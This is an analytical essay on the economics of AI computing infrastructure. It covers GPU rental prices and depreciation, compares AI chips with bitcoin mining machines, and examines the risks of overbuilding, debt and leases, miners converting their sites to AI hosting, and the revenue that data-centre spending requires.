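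The A100 has a longer rental history. Amazon first charged $4.10 an hour for it in 2020, and by September 2026 it rented for $1.02 to $1.58. Zeoli calculates that the rent fell 18 per cent a year, but this probably overstates the decline because the calculation compares a hyperscaler's list price with prices at cheaper cloud providers. Even after this decline, the chip still earned about three times its running cost.

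Demand for A100s grew during 2026. Ornn reports that customers were renting 74 per cent of the listed chips in March and 90 per cent in September, although cloud providers had listed 13 per cent more of them. The short-term rent rose by 20 per cent. Old chips can do some jobs cheaply. On one open-weight model that uses only a small share of its parameters for each token, a fully used A100 produced a million tokens for 12 cents, compared with 27 cents on an H100. On a conventional model, the H100 was slightly cheaper. The measurements used different software set-ups, and Ornn doesn't claim that open-weight models caused the rise in A100 rents.

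정 reports that the H100's rental price rose by 22 per cent in the month to 7 September 2026, as companies that couldn't get newer chips settled for older ones. Nvidia's Jensen Huang had predicted in March 2025 that once Blackwell chips shipped in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away" (the Hopper generation includes the H100 and H200).

Some owners have renewed contracts on good terms. Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reports that CoreWeave signed an A100 contract running into 2029, nine years after the chip's launch. The company had also rebooked a batch of H100s at 95 per cent of the original price when their earlier contract expired. CoreWeave's chief executive picked both examples, so we can't infer typical renewal terms from them.

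A less favourable case appeared in November. According to 钛媒体's *SpaceX被曝下调Blackwell芯片租金最高约35%，并低价转租Anthropic退还的H200芯片*, Anthropic decided not to renew its lease on about 50,000 of SpaceX's H200s. SpaceX offered them to new tenants from early 2027 at about $5 an hour, 23 per cent below the H200 rental price at the time. The lower price means less income for SpaceX, but it is still more than twelve times Zeoli's estimate of an older chip's running cost.

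Early buyers of the H100 seem to have recovered their money. Zeoli considers an H100 that cost $40,000 in the second half of 2023, including its share of the server, network and storage. Rented 70 per cent of the time at the short-term prices of the time, it would have made $32,500 in its first year, $17,800 in its second and $14,700 in its third, recovering its cost in about 17 months. At SemiAnalysis's one-year contract prices, with the customer paying for every hour, that would have taken about 28 months.

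The good results come mostly from a period when computing was scarce. They show that old chips can keep earning during a shortage, but nobody has yet seen what millions of H100s would rent for in a prolonged glut. Ornn's estimates of long-term contract prices imply that in the fourth and fifth years an A100 will rent for 74 per cent of its price on a one-month contract, an H100 for 47 per cent and a B200 for 31 per cent. These are analysts' estimates, at which nobody is obliged to trade, but they suggest that most of the fall in rental prices is over for the A100 and still to come for the B200.

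### What is a used chip worth?

Resale prices would be the most direct evidence of how fast chips lose value, but Rajgopal notes that few used AI chips are sold and that prices swing with shortages and gluts. In an illustration on DSHR's Blog, Rosenthal assumes a two-year gap between chip generations. He guesses that if a chip's owner defaulted on a loan after a year, a buyer might pay 20 per cent of the original price for the chip, when the accounts would still show 80 per cent.

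Rents allow a better estimate of a chip's value, because a buyer should pay no more than the chip will earn. The next table shows the estimated value of an H100 that cost $40,000 in October 2023. It assumes four more years of use, a customer for every hour, running costs of 40 cents an hour and a buyer who wants a return of 10 per cent a year. The rents are SemiAnalysis's one-year contract prices.

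| | October 2025 | March 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rent per hour | $1.70 | $2.35 |
| Value if rents fall 18% a year, like the A100's | $25,700 | $39,700 |
| Value if rents fall 38% a year, like hashprice from 2022 to 2025 | $16,800 | $27,500 |
| Value in the accounts, six-year life | $26,700 | $24,000 |
| Value in the accounts, three-year life | $13,300 | $8,000 |

In October 2025, a six-year life was about right if one expected rents to follow the A100's path, but much too long if one expected them to fall like mining income. By March 2026, even the estimate based on mining income was above the six-year figure. Rents had risen by 38 per cent, and the chip's value had risen by more, 55 to 64 per cent, because its running costs hadn't changed. For the same reason, a fall in rents would reduce the chip's value by a larger percentage.

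### Over how many years should a company spread the cost?

The largest buyers have mostly increased how long they assume their servers will last. The figures in this table come from The Economist, as quoted by Rosenthal, except for CoreWeave's.

| Company | Change in assumed server life | Year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Microsoft | 4 to 6 years | 2022 |
| Alphabet | 4 to 6 years | 2023 |
| CoreWeave | 5 to 6 years | 2023 |
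| Amazon and Oracle | 5 to 6 years | 2024 |
| Meta | 5 to 5½ years | 2025 |
| Amazon, for some equipment | 6 to 5 years | 2025 |

*Hyperscaler depreciation* (Cooper, 2026) describes useful lives of five or six years as the current norm, although the neocloud Nebius used four in its 2024 accounts. Amazon shortened the useful lives it assumes, citing faster technical progress, especially in AI, and expected the change to reduce 2025 operating profit by $700 million, or about 1 per cent. Meta lengthened its useful lives in the same reporting season, which critics took as a sign that managers can choose the number that suits them.

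In November 2025, Michael Burry, an investor known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crisis, called the longer useful lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". He estimated that the industry would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. H100 contract prices had reached their low a month before he made these claims.

Suppose a $40,000 chip earns $12,000 a year, after running costs, for six years. If the owner spreads the purchase price over six years, they deduct $6,667 a year and report an annual profit of $5,333. If the owner spreads it over three years, they deduct $13,333 a year and report a loss of $1,333 in each of the first three years, then a profit of $12,000 in each of the next three. Total profit over the six years is $32,000 either way.

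The choice of useful life matters most to companies whose spending is growing. Suppose a company has increased its chip purchases by 50 per cent a year and buys $100 billion of chips this year. It would deduct about $46 billion this year with six-year lives and $70 billion with three-year lives, so the shorter life would cut its profit by about $25 billion. If it had bought $100 billion of chips every year, it would deduct $100 billion with either life.

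The Economist estimated that depreciating AI chips over three years would cut the combined value of five large AI companies by $780 billion, and that doing so over two years would cut it by $1.6 trillion. It assumed that investors would keep paying the same multiple of reported profit. That assumption probably exaggerates the effect, since a different depreciation schedule doesn't change the cash a company receives, and investors can already read the schedules in its accounts.

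Burry has drawn replies both from people who sell or rent chips and from people who do not. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said that six-year-old A100s were still running at full capacity. In November 2026 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that better software keeps old hardware productive for longer. Cooper, who writes about accounting for investors, adds that under accounting rules a machine's lifespan depends on how long the particular company expects to use it, so two companies can honestly reach different estimates. A company that plans to sell its chips after three years should also depreciate only the value it expects them to lose by then, which narrows the difference between the two schedules.

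Cooper also argues that managers have a reason to be realistic about how long chips will last, because mistakes eventually show up in the accounts. If the owner of the $40,000 chip finds after three years that it will last only one more, the entire remaining $20,000 comes off the fourth year's profit. Amazon took about $920 million of such charges on equipment it retired early. The prospect of a charge restrains managers only partly, because the earlier profits stay in the accounts and investors may have paid a high price for the shares before the charge appears.

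Burry's critics have the better evidence on how long chips stay useful, but that evidence doesn't show how a chip's cost should be spread over those years. Zeoli accepts a six-year life but objects to deducting the same amount each year, because a chip earns most when it is new. For the H100 bought in 2023, an equal deduction is 21 per cent of the first year's cash, and would be 56 per cent of the sixth year's cash if the chip then rented for $2.35. Zeoli prefers an established method that would deduct $11,400 in the first year and $1,900 in the sixth. Lenders already expect an early return, since loans backed by chips usually fall due within three to five years.

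Rajgopal separates how a company accounts for a chip from whether the chip is a good investment. A company can depreciate a chip sensibly and still earn less on it than its shareholders could have earned elsewhere. It may also have to buy new chips to keep up with rivals while its old ones still work well.

### How does this compare with mining machines?

Butler (2022), in *The problem with bitcoin miners*, made a similar argument about mining. Miners used equal deductions over five years, which suits a machine with steady output, but Butler compared a mining machine to an oil well that produces less every year. A company that keeps buying such machines can report profits while it is growing, then report losses when investors stop funding new purchases. (Butler had bet against the shares of some of the companies discussed.)

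For each quarter since Bitcoin began, Butler plotted how much of a new machine's five-year bitcoin output was still to come. The curves all fall faster than the value in the accounts. According to Rosenthal, the earliest machines had almost nothing left after about five quarters, while recent ones lasted about four years. Network data give a similar picture if each machine's income falls at a steady rate:

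| Machine and starting date | Average yearly fall in income | Time to earn half of five years' income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bitcoin ASIC, January 2013 | 99% | about 2 months |
| Bitcoin ASIC, January 2017 | 63% | 8 months |
| Bitcoin ASIC, January 2022 | 40% | 15 months |
| A100, 2020 | 18% | 23 months |
| Machine with steady income | 0% | 30 months |

The mining figures are in bitcoin and the A100 figures are in dollars, all before running costs. Income from mining machines lasted longer as chip progress slowed, although the halvings in 2020 and 2024 hid part of this improvement.

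Rosenthal, who puts a mining machine's profitable life at about 16 months, objects that Butler's curves are too generous because they ignore electricity. The objection is correct for mining but matters much less for the A100. Its power costs only about 5 cents per rented hour, so rent can cover that cost almost to the end of the chip's curve.

Faster progress could still shorten the lives of AI chips. Nvidia used to introduce a new generation about every two years and now aims for one every year. If each generation improves as much as before, a chip will face twice as much new competition during its first four years, when it earns most of its money.

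## How could too much AI computing be built, and who would bear the loss?

An AI chip earns most of its income in its first few years, so its owner does badly if many new chips arrive during that time. Builders order capacity one to five years before it opens, relying heavily on current rents and knowing only part of what their rivals have ordered. The industry can therefore build too much even if each order looks sensible. If rents then fell, neoclouds' shareholders and the lenders who financed their chips would probably lose first. Hyperscalers have enough other income to keep paying their leases, which run for up to 30 years, so their shareholders would bear the loss gradually.

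### How does a delay lead to overbuilding?

Suppose an industry has 100 units of capacity and charges a rent of 100, which just covers the cost of a new site. Demand then doubles and, with a demand elasticity of 1, the rent doubles too. Another 100 units of capacity would bring the rent back to 100. A site takes two years to build, and each year builders order enough to fill the apparent shortfall, without counting what their rivals already have under construction.

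| Year | Capacity running | Rent | New orders |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 200 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | none |
| 3 | 300 | 67 | none |

In year 1 none of the new capacity has opened, so the shortage looks as bad as before and builders order the same amount again. By year 3 every unit has a customer, but the rent is a third too low to pay for the newest sites. If builders could see half their rivals' construction, they would order only 50 units in year 1, and the rent would fall to 80. With a five-year wait and no information about rivals, they would order the missing capacity five times over.

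If demand rises by another 50 per cent by year 3, the rent will be 100 and the second round of orders will have been justified.

Late openings make the problem worse. Suppose half of the first order opens a year late. In year 2 capacity is only 150 and the rent is still 133, so builders order another 50 units. The late sites open in year 3 along with the second order, and the rent falls to 67 anyway. A year later the extra 50 units lower it to 57. If builders cancel the late sites instead, the final rent is 67, but anyone who counted announced projects would have overestimated capacity by 50 units.

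Miners ordered machines in similar conditions in 2021. They usually paid 25 to 50 per cent of the price long before delivery, according to *Q2-2022 Report* (Harper, Balmy Investor and colleagues, 2022). Many spent all their capital on these deposits and expected to raise the rest before the machines arrived. A miner who had paid half of the peak price of $119 per TH/s still owed about $60 per TH/s. By the end of June 2022 new machines cost about $45 per TH/s, so abandoning the order and buying another machine would have been cheaper.

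Cancelling the order for the first machine wouldn't have kept it off the network for long, because its maker could have sold it to someone else. During a shortage, AI chips from cancelled orders would also go to other buyers. Cancelling a building before construction starts, however, reduces supply.

### How long does AI capacity take to arrive?

Some of the longest waits are for electrical equipment and grid connections. *From Bitcoin to AI* (Bajarin, 2025) gives typical delivery times for the equipment, and *CleanSpark获66亿AI租赁 比特币挖矿后转型亮点* (CFi.CN, 2026) gives the schedule for a site that the miner CleanSpark is building in Sandersville, Georgia.

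| Item | Typical wait |
| --- | --- |
| Rented computing, as of April 2026 | at least four or five months |
| Medium-voltage transformers and switchgear | one to two years |
| Large substation transformers | two to three years |
| Grid connection in important markets | up to four years or more |
| New gas turbine | four to seven years |
| First hall at Sandersville, from signing the lease | about 16 months |

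Sandersville is quicker because CleanSpark already had a site with power. Elsewhere, chips can arrive before there is anywhere to plug them in. In November 2025, Microsoft's Satya Nadella said this was the company's main problem, more than any shortage of chips. Nvidia counts chips in storage as sales, but they add no computing to the market until their data center opens.

Announcements are an unreliable guide to what will open. In July 2026 CleanSpark's future tenant also signed a letter of intent for the company's land in Texas, with up to 885 megawatts of power, according to CFi.CN's *CleanSpark签66亿20年数据中心大单 AI转型首单落地* (2026). By November the tenant's exclusive right to negotiate had expired because of regulatory changes. CleanSpark is still talking to that tenant and others, and expects the power equipment to start operating between mid-2027 and 2028. Counting those 885 megawatts in July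 would have been premature, but removing them in November might also be a mistake. 24/7 Wall St.'s *MARA Holdings Q3 2026* (2026) reports that two data-centre leases at another miner, MARA, could be delayed until 2027.

Some builders don't have a tenant. Adam Sullivan of Core Scientific told DCD that he worried about how many companies were building "purely on spec" for delivery around 2028. Those sites will open even if the present shortage has ended by then.

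### What happened to loans secured on mining machines?

A mining machine is poor collateral because its resale price and its owner's income both depend on hashprice. Harper and colleagues estimated in mid-2022 that miners owed $3 billion to $4 billion on such loans. They measured each borrower's ability to pay with the debt cover:

debt cover = monthly income after electricity ÷ monthly loan payment

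Below 1, the machine doesn't earn enough to pay its loan. In their standard case the borrower finances 75 per cent of the price at 15 per cent interest and repays the loan over 18 months. Power costs 5 cents per kilowatt-hour. Applied to a machine bought on 1 January 2022, this gives:

| Per TH/s | January 2022 | End of June 2022 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly income after electricity | $6.24 | $1.23 |
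| Monthly loan payment | $5.13 | $4.87 |
| Debt cover | 1.2 | 0.25 |
| Loan still outstanding | $76 | $51 |
| Price of a new machine | $101 | $45 |

By June the owner couldn't make the loan payments from income or pay off the loan by selling the machine. Harper and colleagues found that debt cover had fallen below 1 for every loan they modelled, regardless of the month it began.

They also found that large forced sales usually brought 10 to 25 per cent less than the market price. A lender who seized this machine in June would have recovered 66 to 79 per cent of the money still owed. One who waited until December would have recovered 22 to 27 per cent, because machine prices had fallen to about $15 by then. Lenders who had funded their loans with customers' deposits were in the most danger, because depositors could ask for their money back long before the miners repaid the loans.

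Actual recoveries varied just as much. In August 2022 Stronghold Digital Mining gave up about 26,200 machines to cancel $67.4 million of debt, or roughly $2,600 a machine. By December, a good machine of that generation sold for about $1,640. In November 2022 Iris Energy, now IREN, disclosed that machines in two of its subsidiaries were making about $2 million a month, while the loan payments were $7 million a month. It estimated the machines were worth $65 million to $70 million and the subsidiaries owed about $103 million. The parent company hadn't guaranteed the loans, so it let the subsidiaries default and kept its data centres. In 2025 it paid the lender another $20 million to settle the dispute.

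Core Scientific's creditors did much better. When the company left bankruptcy in January 2024, lenders exchanged about $400 million of debt for shares, which roughly quadrupled in price by the end of the year. Much of that gain came after CoreWeave agreed to rent space for AI chips at Core's sites. Lenders who had financed mining machines recovered their money largely because of the company's power connections.

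### How are AI companies borrowing?

AI companies borrow in several ways, and the risk to the lender depends mostly on who has promised to repay.

Hyperscalers sell ordinary bonds, which they can repay from all of their profits. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reports in *Financing the AI infrastructure boom* that most of these bonds run for more than five years. A hyperscaler can therefore survive several poor years before a bond falls due, whereas a miner with an 18-month loan had to earn its money back quickly. The paper also reports that the cost of insuring the bonds against default has risen, especially for companies with weaker credit ratings.

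Neoclouds borrow against their chips and their customers' contracts. CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion this way in 2023, with H100s as part of the collateral. These loans are the most similar to the mining loans, although miners had no long contracts to borrow against.

Hyperscalers also use separate companies to keep borrowing off their own balance sheets. Outside investors own most of each company, which borrows privately and builds a data centre. The hyperscaler keeps a minority share, promises to rent the building or buy its capacity, and may give guarantees. The BIS calls this "shadow borrowing", according to Insurance Journal (2026).

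In October 2025 Meta arranged about $27 billion for a site in Louisiana with Blue Owl, whose funds own 80 per cent of the venture. Meta's first lease lasts four years, but Meta guarantees part of the site's value if it leaves within the first 16 years. GlobeSt (2026) reports that landlords often ask for such guarantees as hyperscalers shorten their leases to about five years. If a hyperscaler guaranteed that a building would be worth $800 million and the building sold for $500 million, the hyperscaler would owe $300 million. Accounting rules require it to record that debt in advance only if it considers the payment probable.

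Ordinary leases are the largest of these promises. Moody's (2026), a credit-rating agency, counted $969 billion of future lease payments at five hyperscalers at the end of 2025, about double the amount a year earlier. Leases that had not yet begun, which don't appear on the balance sheet, made up $662 billion of this, 13 per cent more than the companies' debt as Moody's measures it. Such leases had reached about $1.3 trillion by October 2026.

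9fin's much larger total of $2.7 trillion in off-balance-sheet commitments includes equipment orders as well as leases, and covers chip makers and satellite operators as well as hyperscalers. An order for chips is less like a debt than a lease is, because the buyer receives something it can use or sell. IFR (2026) reports that the rating agency Moody's disagrees with its rival S&P about the leases, and expects heavy use of them to damage companies' credit.

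Suppliers also take on some of the risk. Core Scientific (2026) has signed 15-year agreements, worth more than $14 billion, to rent about 530 megawatts of data-center capacity to the chip maker AMD. AMD presumably wants the space for customers who buy its chips. If those customers don't materialize, AMD will lose chip sales and still owe the rent.

### Who pays if a large tenant can't?

Suppose a neocloud rents a 100-megawatt building and fills it with $3.8 billion of chips and related equipment. Jensen Huang's figure of $50 billion per gigawatt implies $5 billion for a site this size, and roughly $3.8 billion remains after subtracting the cost of the building. The neocloud borrows 80 per cent of the $3.8 billion at 10 per cent interest over five years. One AI developer rents all the computing at $13.45 million per megawatt a year, the average in Nscale's contracts. The neocloud pays $1.76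 million per megawatt a year in rent, the rate that Core's agreements with AMD imply. This example uses invented loan terms and leaves out staff and maintenance costs.

| Millions of dollars a year | The developer pays | It fails, and new customers pay half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Income from computing | 1,345 | 672 |
| Rent for the building | 176 | 176 |
| Electricity at 5 cents | 44 | 44 |
| Left to repay the loan | 1,125 | 452 |
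| Loan payment due | 802 | 802 |

If the neocloud's income falls by more than 24 per cent, it cannot pay its loan. Its shareholders lose their money first. If income fell by half, the lenders would eventually recover about 56 per cent of what they were owed, provided rents fell no further and the chips lasted five years.

The landlord is much safer, because whoever ends up with the chips needs somewhere to run them. Income from the chips could fall by 84 per cent and still cover the building and the electricity. But the landlord could lose money if the next owner moves the chips elsewhere or demands a lower rent, which is easier when other buildings are empty.

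Core Scientific is in the landlord's position. It leases about 590 of its 1,100 contracted megawatts to CoreWeave and most of the rest to AMD. Ehsan (2026) says in *Core Scientific Is Quitting Bitcoin Mining* that the company depends on one dominant tenant and has heavy debts. Core Scientific reports that its long-term debt rose from $1.06 billion to $4.3 billion in the first half of 2026. It added a loan of up to $1.125 billion in November, according to CoinLab's *Core Scientific secures $1.125B loan for AI data centers* (2026). CoreWeave has reduced Core Scientific's exposure a little by paying for some of the construction, including $129.9 million of the $389.2 million that Core Scientific spent in the first quarter.

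Core has had this problem before with Celsius, a cryptocurrency lender whose machines it housed. Celsius went bankrupt in July 2022 and disputed its power charges. Core listed that dispute among its difficulties when it warned that it might run out of cash.

A guarantee from a hyperscaler can shift the loss from a miner to the hyperscaler. In December 2025, the miner Hut 8 leased 245 megawatts in Louisiana to the neocloud Fluidstack for $7 billion over 15 years, for computing that Anthropic will use. Google guaranteed the rent, so it would have to pay if Anthropic couldn't pay Fluidstack and Fluidstack couldn't pay Hut 8. Google would then have a strong reason to find another use for the building. Insider Monkey's *Riot Platforms (RIOT) & CleanSpark (CLSK)* reports that Riot, another miner, leased 191 megawatts directly to Anthropic for $9.1 billion over 20 years. Riot therefore depends on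 Anthropic's ability to pay for two decades, unless the lease includes a guarantee.

Most hyperscalers could absorb such a loss. CleanSpark's Sandersville lease brings in about $330 million a year, and Meta's operations generated almost that much cash per day in the second quarter of 2026. A hyperscaler's combined lease commitments would be harder to absorb. Microsoft's off-balance-sheet leases grew from $92.7 billion to $329.1 billion in one fiscal year, 9fin reports. Spread over an assumed 15 years, they would cost about $22 billion a year. Microsoft could pay that from its other businesses, but its shareholders would earn less.

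Oracle is more exposed than Microsoft or Alphabet because its creditors depend more on a single developer, OpenAI. Oracle is taking on leases with outside landlords for OpenAI's Stargate programme, and it would still owe the rent if OpenAI couldn't pay. Its off-balance-sheet commitments reached $273.3 billion at the end of May 2026, according to *Five US tech giants' hidden debts soar to $1.65tn*.

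The ability to pay also affects how a glut would end. Overstretched miners had to sell coins and machines within months. A hyperscaler can keep unprofitable data centres running for years, which protects its lenders, but the extra capacity holds down the rents other owners can charge. Most hyperscalers now have negative free cash flow, however, so even they need willing investors. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, a 2026 paper by St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues at Microsoft, warns that investors may already be taking as much risk as they can, which would make further borrowing more expensive.

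Many of these lenders get their money from people saving for retirement. BIS officials say that off-balance-sheet deals increase the exposure of insurers and private credit funds, which lend outside the public bond market, according to Bloomberg's *AI Hyperscalers’ Shadow Borrowing Bolsters Private Credit Risks* (2026). The European Central Bank modelled a scenario in which disappointing AI revenue causes losses throughout private credit. In that scenario, pension funds lose 5 to 6 per cent of their assets, insurers about 4 per cent, and banks at most 1.3 per cent of their equity, according to Shaping Tomorrow's *Off the Books* (2026).

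Those losses are serious but far from a repeat of 2008, when banks failed. In January, BIS's *Financing the AI boom* (2026) also called the risks to financial stability moderate. It added that share prices had risen much further than bond prices would justify, so shareholders may have the most to lose. Borrowing has grown a lot since then, and the BIS has also noted that banks provide credit lines to the off-balance-sheet companies, so banks could bear some of the losses.

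### How did miners turn their sites into AI data centres?

Core Scientific's accounts show why miners wanted to switch to AI hosting. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's own mining brought in $21.5 million and cost $33.7 million, including $17.9 million for power. AI hosting brought in $136.7 million at a gross margin of 59 per cent. A year earlier, the company's own mining had supplied 79 per cent of revenue.

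In July the company said only that it was converting its remaining mining sites "as circumstances allow". PRISM MarketView's *CleanSpark and Core Scientific Bet Big on AI* (2026) reports that it has since set a deadline of 31 December to stop mining. AI customers were providing about 92 per cent of its revenue when it set that deadline, according to Ehsan.

Other miners have signed large leases but have yet to receive most of the income. CleanSpark (2026) describes its Sandersville tenant as a global technology company with a high credit rating. The 20-year lease is worth about $6.6 billion, and the tenant also pays for taxes, insurance and upkeep. The tenant has the option to extend the lease by ten years, which would bring the total to $11.6 billion. CleanSpark has arranged all the financing and started construction, and the first hall is due in the last quarter of 2027. Hut 8 (2026) also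 describes its contracted projects as moving toward delivery, so it has yet to earn most of the income from its $26.6 billion of AI contracts.

These companies still depend on bitcoin. CleanSpark ended its fiscal year with $1.3 billion of cash and bitcoin, but $1.1 billion of that was bitcoin, and bitcoin's price has fallen sharply since October. PRISM MarketView reports that several miners have sold coins to pay for construction, repay debt or cover their costs.

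Converting a site means replacing nearly everything between the grid connection and the chips. Bajarin describes the differences:

| | Mining site | AI site |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power per rack | about 10 kilowatts | 120 to 180 kilowatts for the newest chips |
| Cooling | air | liquid |
| Voltage supplied to the machines | 208 to 240 volts | 480 volts or more |
| Backup generators | few or none | 1.2 to 2 times the computing load |
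| Network | modest | fast links between chips and several fibre routes out |
| Building cost per megawatt | a few hundred thousand dollars | $6 million to $13 million |

Miners can switch off when power is expensive and lose only the income from those hours. AI customers expect power at least 99.98 per cent of the time, which allows less than two hours of outages a year. A mining building also needs stronger floors to hold AI racks, which are heavier. Some remote mining sites lack an adequate fibre connection, which makes them unsuitable for AI even if they have plentiful power.

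A site used to train models may not need to meet the full standard, because developers save their progress regularly and can resume from the last saved point after a power failure. Sullivan told DCD that some customers accept fewer backup systems, which can save a few million dollars per megawatt. But Applied Digital, another former miner, made a loss in early 2024 after faulty transformers caused a long outage at its North Dakota site.

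Core wrote off $266.5 million of property and equipment in the first quarter of 2026, probably mostly mining assets that an AI site could not use. The power connection kept its value because it could save an AI company years of waiting. Bajarin expects this advantage to shrink as hyperscalers secure more land and power of their own.

### What could AI sites become?

The owner of an AI site would start with more durable assets than a miner had. At Huang's figure of $50 million per megawatt, roughly a quarter of the money goes into the building and its power and cooling equipment. In January 2022, for each megawatt, a miner spent about $3.4 million on machines and only a few hundred thousand dollars on the site.

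Most obviously, owners could reuse an AI building for newer AI chips, but only if its cooling can handle them, and Bajarin expects future racks to need more than 200 kilowatts each. Owners could also rent the space for ordinary cloud services or scientific computing, although sites far from cities suit some of those customers poorly. All these uses depend on demand for computing, so a broad glut would lower the value of both the building and the chips.

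Going back to bitcoin mining would recover almost none of the income from an AI lease. At the hashprice of 6 December 2026, a megawatt of Bitmain's S21 XP machines would earn about $77,000 a year after electricity, before paying for the machines. Riot's deal with Anthropic, a lease like the one at Sandersville, comes to about $2.4 million per megawatt a year.

The land, grid connection and generators have uses outside computing. An owner with generators and permission to supply the grid could sell a megawatt of power for about $438,000 a year at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, before paying for fuel. Factories could use the grid connection, though few need hundreds of megawatts in one place. Miners got a better price for their sites because AI companies urgently needed the same connections. Few of Core Scientific's lenders could have counted on demand from AI to get their money back when the company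 filed for bankruptcy, three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

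## How should forecasts of AI data-centre investment use the mining record?

Based on the mining record, forecasters should assume that a new chip's income will fall after it starts work, calculate how much it must therefore earn in its first year, and compare that with what customers are paying. At the rents of late November 2026, a new AI chip easily earns enough if it can start work soon, but may not if it has to wait three years for power. Forecasts of capital spending are no substitute for this comparison, because companies can build a great deal even when returns are poor.

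### What are the forecasts predicting?

A forecast may predict how much computing capacity companies will build, how much of it customers will use or how much it will earn. Companies can build and use a lot of capacity and still earn little from it. In 2022 miners increased their hash rate by 41 per cent and kept most of their capacity running, but many lost nearly everything.

McKinsey's *Maximizing every dollar in the data center race* (2025) expects investors to put $7 trillion into data centres over five years. It describes overbuilding as "not much of a risk at all", because new models and new uses would absorb any spare capacity, as happened with broadband. This argument about use may well be right, but customers might use the spare capacity only at rents too low to pay for it.

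The mining record is more informative about how rivals' purchases affect the income of existing machines than about how much AI data centres will be used. It can't help much with forecasts of use because a mining network pays for every machine that runs. AI demand is also unusually hard to predict. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that after two years of growth at around 1,000 per cent a year, nobody can forecast the next year's rate with any useful precision.

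### How much revenue does the spending require?

Wang and Chen give a simple test of whether AI infrastructure pays for itself:

yearly revenue ≥ C ÷ L + running costs + r × K

Before running costs, data-centre owners need to earn enough each year to cover their capital spending divided by the number of years the assets last, plus the return investors require on the capital invested. For a single year's spending of $700 billion and a required return of 10 per cent, that is initially about $187 billion a year if everything lasts six years, and $303 billion if it lasts three.

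These amounts are somewhat too high, because buildings outlast chips. Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, put the life of a data-centre building at roughly 20 years. If a third of the money goes into buildings and power equipment that last 20 years, the requirement falls to $159 billion with six-year chips and $237 billion with three-year chips.

The test covers only one year's spending, and the next year's spending adds to the revenue needed. According to الاقتصادية's *إنفاق عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي مرشح لتجاوز 1.2 تريليون دولار في 2027* (2026), strategists at Goldman Sachs expect five companies to spend $1.2 trillion in 2027 and to need about $300 billion of AI revenue a year to break even. If chips last six years and buildings take the same share of spending as before, the test requires $273 billion a year before running costs for the 2027 spending alone. The companies would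 need more to cover what they had already spent, unless their investors accept a lower return.

Wang and Chen conclude from a review of published evidence that AI is "a real technological revolution with localized bubble dynamics". They see the most risk in privately held model developers with very high valuations, software companies with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, and less in the large infrastructure companies that already earn high profits. They don't put figures into their formula or run the statistical tests they describe for explosive price rises, so their conclusion is an informed judgement that the data might not support.

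### How much must a chip earn if rents are falling?

The revenue test treats every year of a chip's life alike. Mining machines earned most of their money early, and AI chips have done the same, though less sharply. Suppose a chip's income after running costs falls by a fraction f each year, the chip lasts n years, investors want a return of r, and the income arrives at the start of each year. Then

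first-year income ÷ price = (1 − q) ÷ (1 − qⁿ), where q = (1 − f) ÷ (1 + r)

With a return of 10 per cent, the chip has to earn these shares of its price in the first year:

| Yearly fall in income | Five-year life | Three-year life |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 24% | 37% |
| 18%, like the A100's rent since 2020 | 33% | 43% |
| 30% | 41% | 49% |
| 38%, like hashprice from 2022 to 2025 | 46% | 53% |

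Shortening the chip's life from five years to three raises the requirement by half if rents hold, but by only a fifth if rents fall by 30 per cent a year, because the chip would then earn little in its fourth and fifth years. A forecaster worried about falling rents should therefore spend more time on rents than on how long chips last, although much of the public argument about AI investment concerns chip life.

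If income falls continuously at 30 per cent a year, rather than in yearly steps, the chip's starting income has to be higher, at a yearly rate of about 50 per cent of its price.

A forecaster can estimate the fall in rents from forecasts of capacity and demand. If capacity grows by 60 per cent in a year and the price elasticity of demand is 1, rents stay level only if demand at a given price also grows by 60 per cent. Rents fall by 18 per cent if demand grows by 31 per cent, and by 30 per cent if it grows by 12 per cent. Anyone who expects rents to fall by 30 per cent every year is therefore predicting either a severe slowdown in demand growth or capacity growth above 60 per cent a year.

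A high starting income doesn't guarantee a good result. The mining machine bought in January 2022 seemed likely to earn 73 per cent of its price in its first year, well above every figure in the table, but it earned 29 per cent.

### Does an AI rack pay for itself in a year?

Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) estimate in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that a new AI data centre recovers its cost in about a year at on-demand prices. They base this on a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips, which costs $3 million, or $4.5 million with its share of the land, building, power and cooling. In October 2025 CoreWeave advertised such a rack for $756 an hour, Amazon for $762 and Oracle for $1,152. At CoreWeave's price, a rack in constant use brings in $6.62 million a year and costs about $190,000 to run.

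Simple division gives a payback period of eight months, so "about a year" leaves some room for error. Carpinelli and colleagues left out several factors, including idle time, broken chips, discounts on long contracts, the owner's spending on software and administration, and extra income from storage and networking. They didn't expect these omissions to change the estimate radically.

The table tests this by changing the rent and the share of hours rented. The contract discount is the October 2025 gap between the one-year H100 contract price and SemiAnalysis's composite index. The last row assumes a rack draws 120 kilowatts and earns the average rent in Nscale's five-year contracts.

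| Assumption | First-year income after running costs | Share of the $4.5 million cost | Payback if income holds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advertised price, never idle | $6.43 million | 143% | 8 months |
| Advertised price, rented 70% of the time | $4.45 million | 99% | 12 months |
| Contract 40% below the advertised price | $3.78 million | 84% | 14 months |
| April 2026 B200 rent ($3.68), never idle | $2.13 million | 47% | 25 months |
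| April 2026 B200 rent, rented 70% of the time | $1.43 million | 32% | 38 months |
| Five-year contract | $1.42 million | 32% | 38 months |

Idle time and ordinary discounts make only a modest difference, as Carpinelli and colleagues expected, but the price makes a much larger one. CoreWeave's advertised rate comes to $10.50 per chip-hour, nearly three times the composite rent for a B200 six months later. Customers will pay more for 72 closely linked chips than for 72 separate ones, so the April rows are probably too pessimistic, but the links are unlikely to explain the whole gap.

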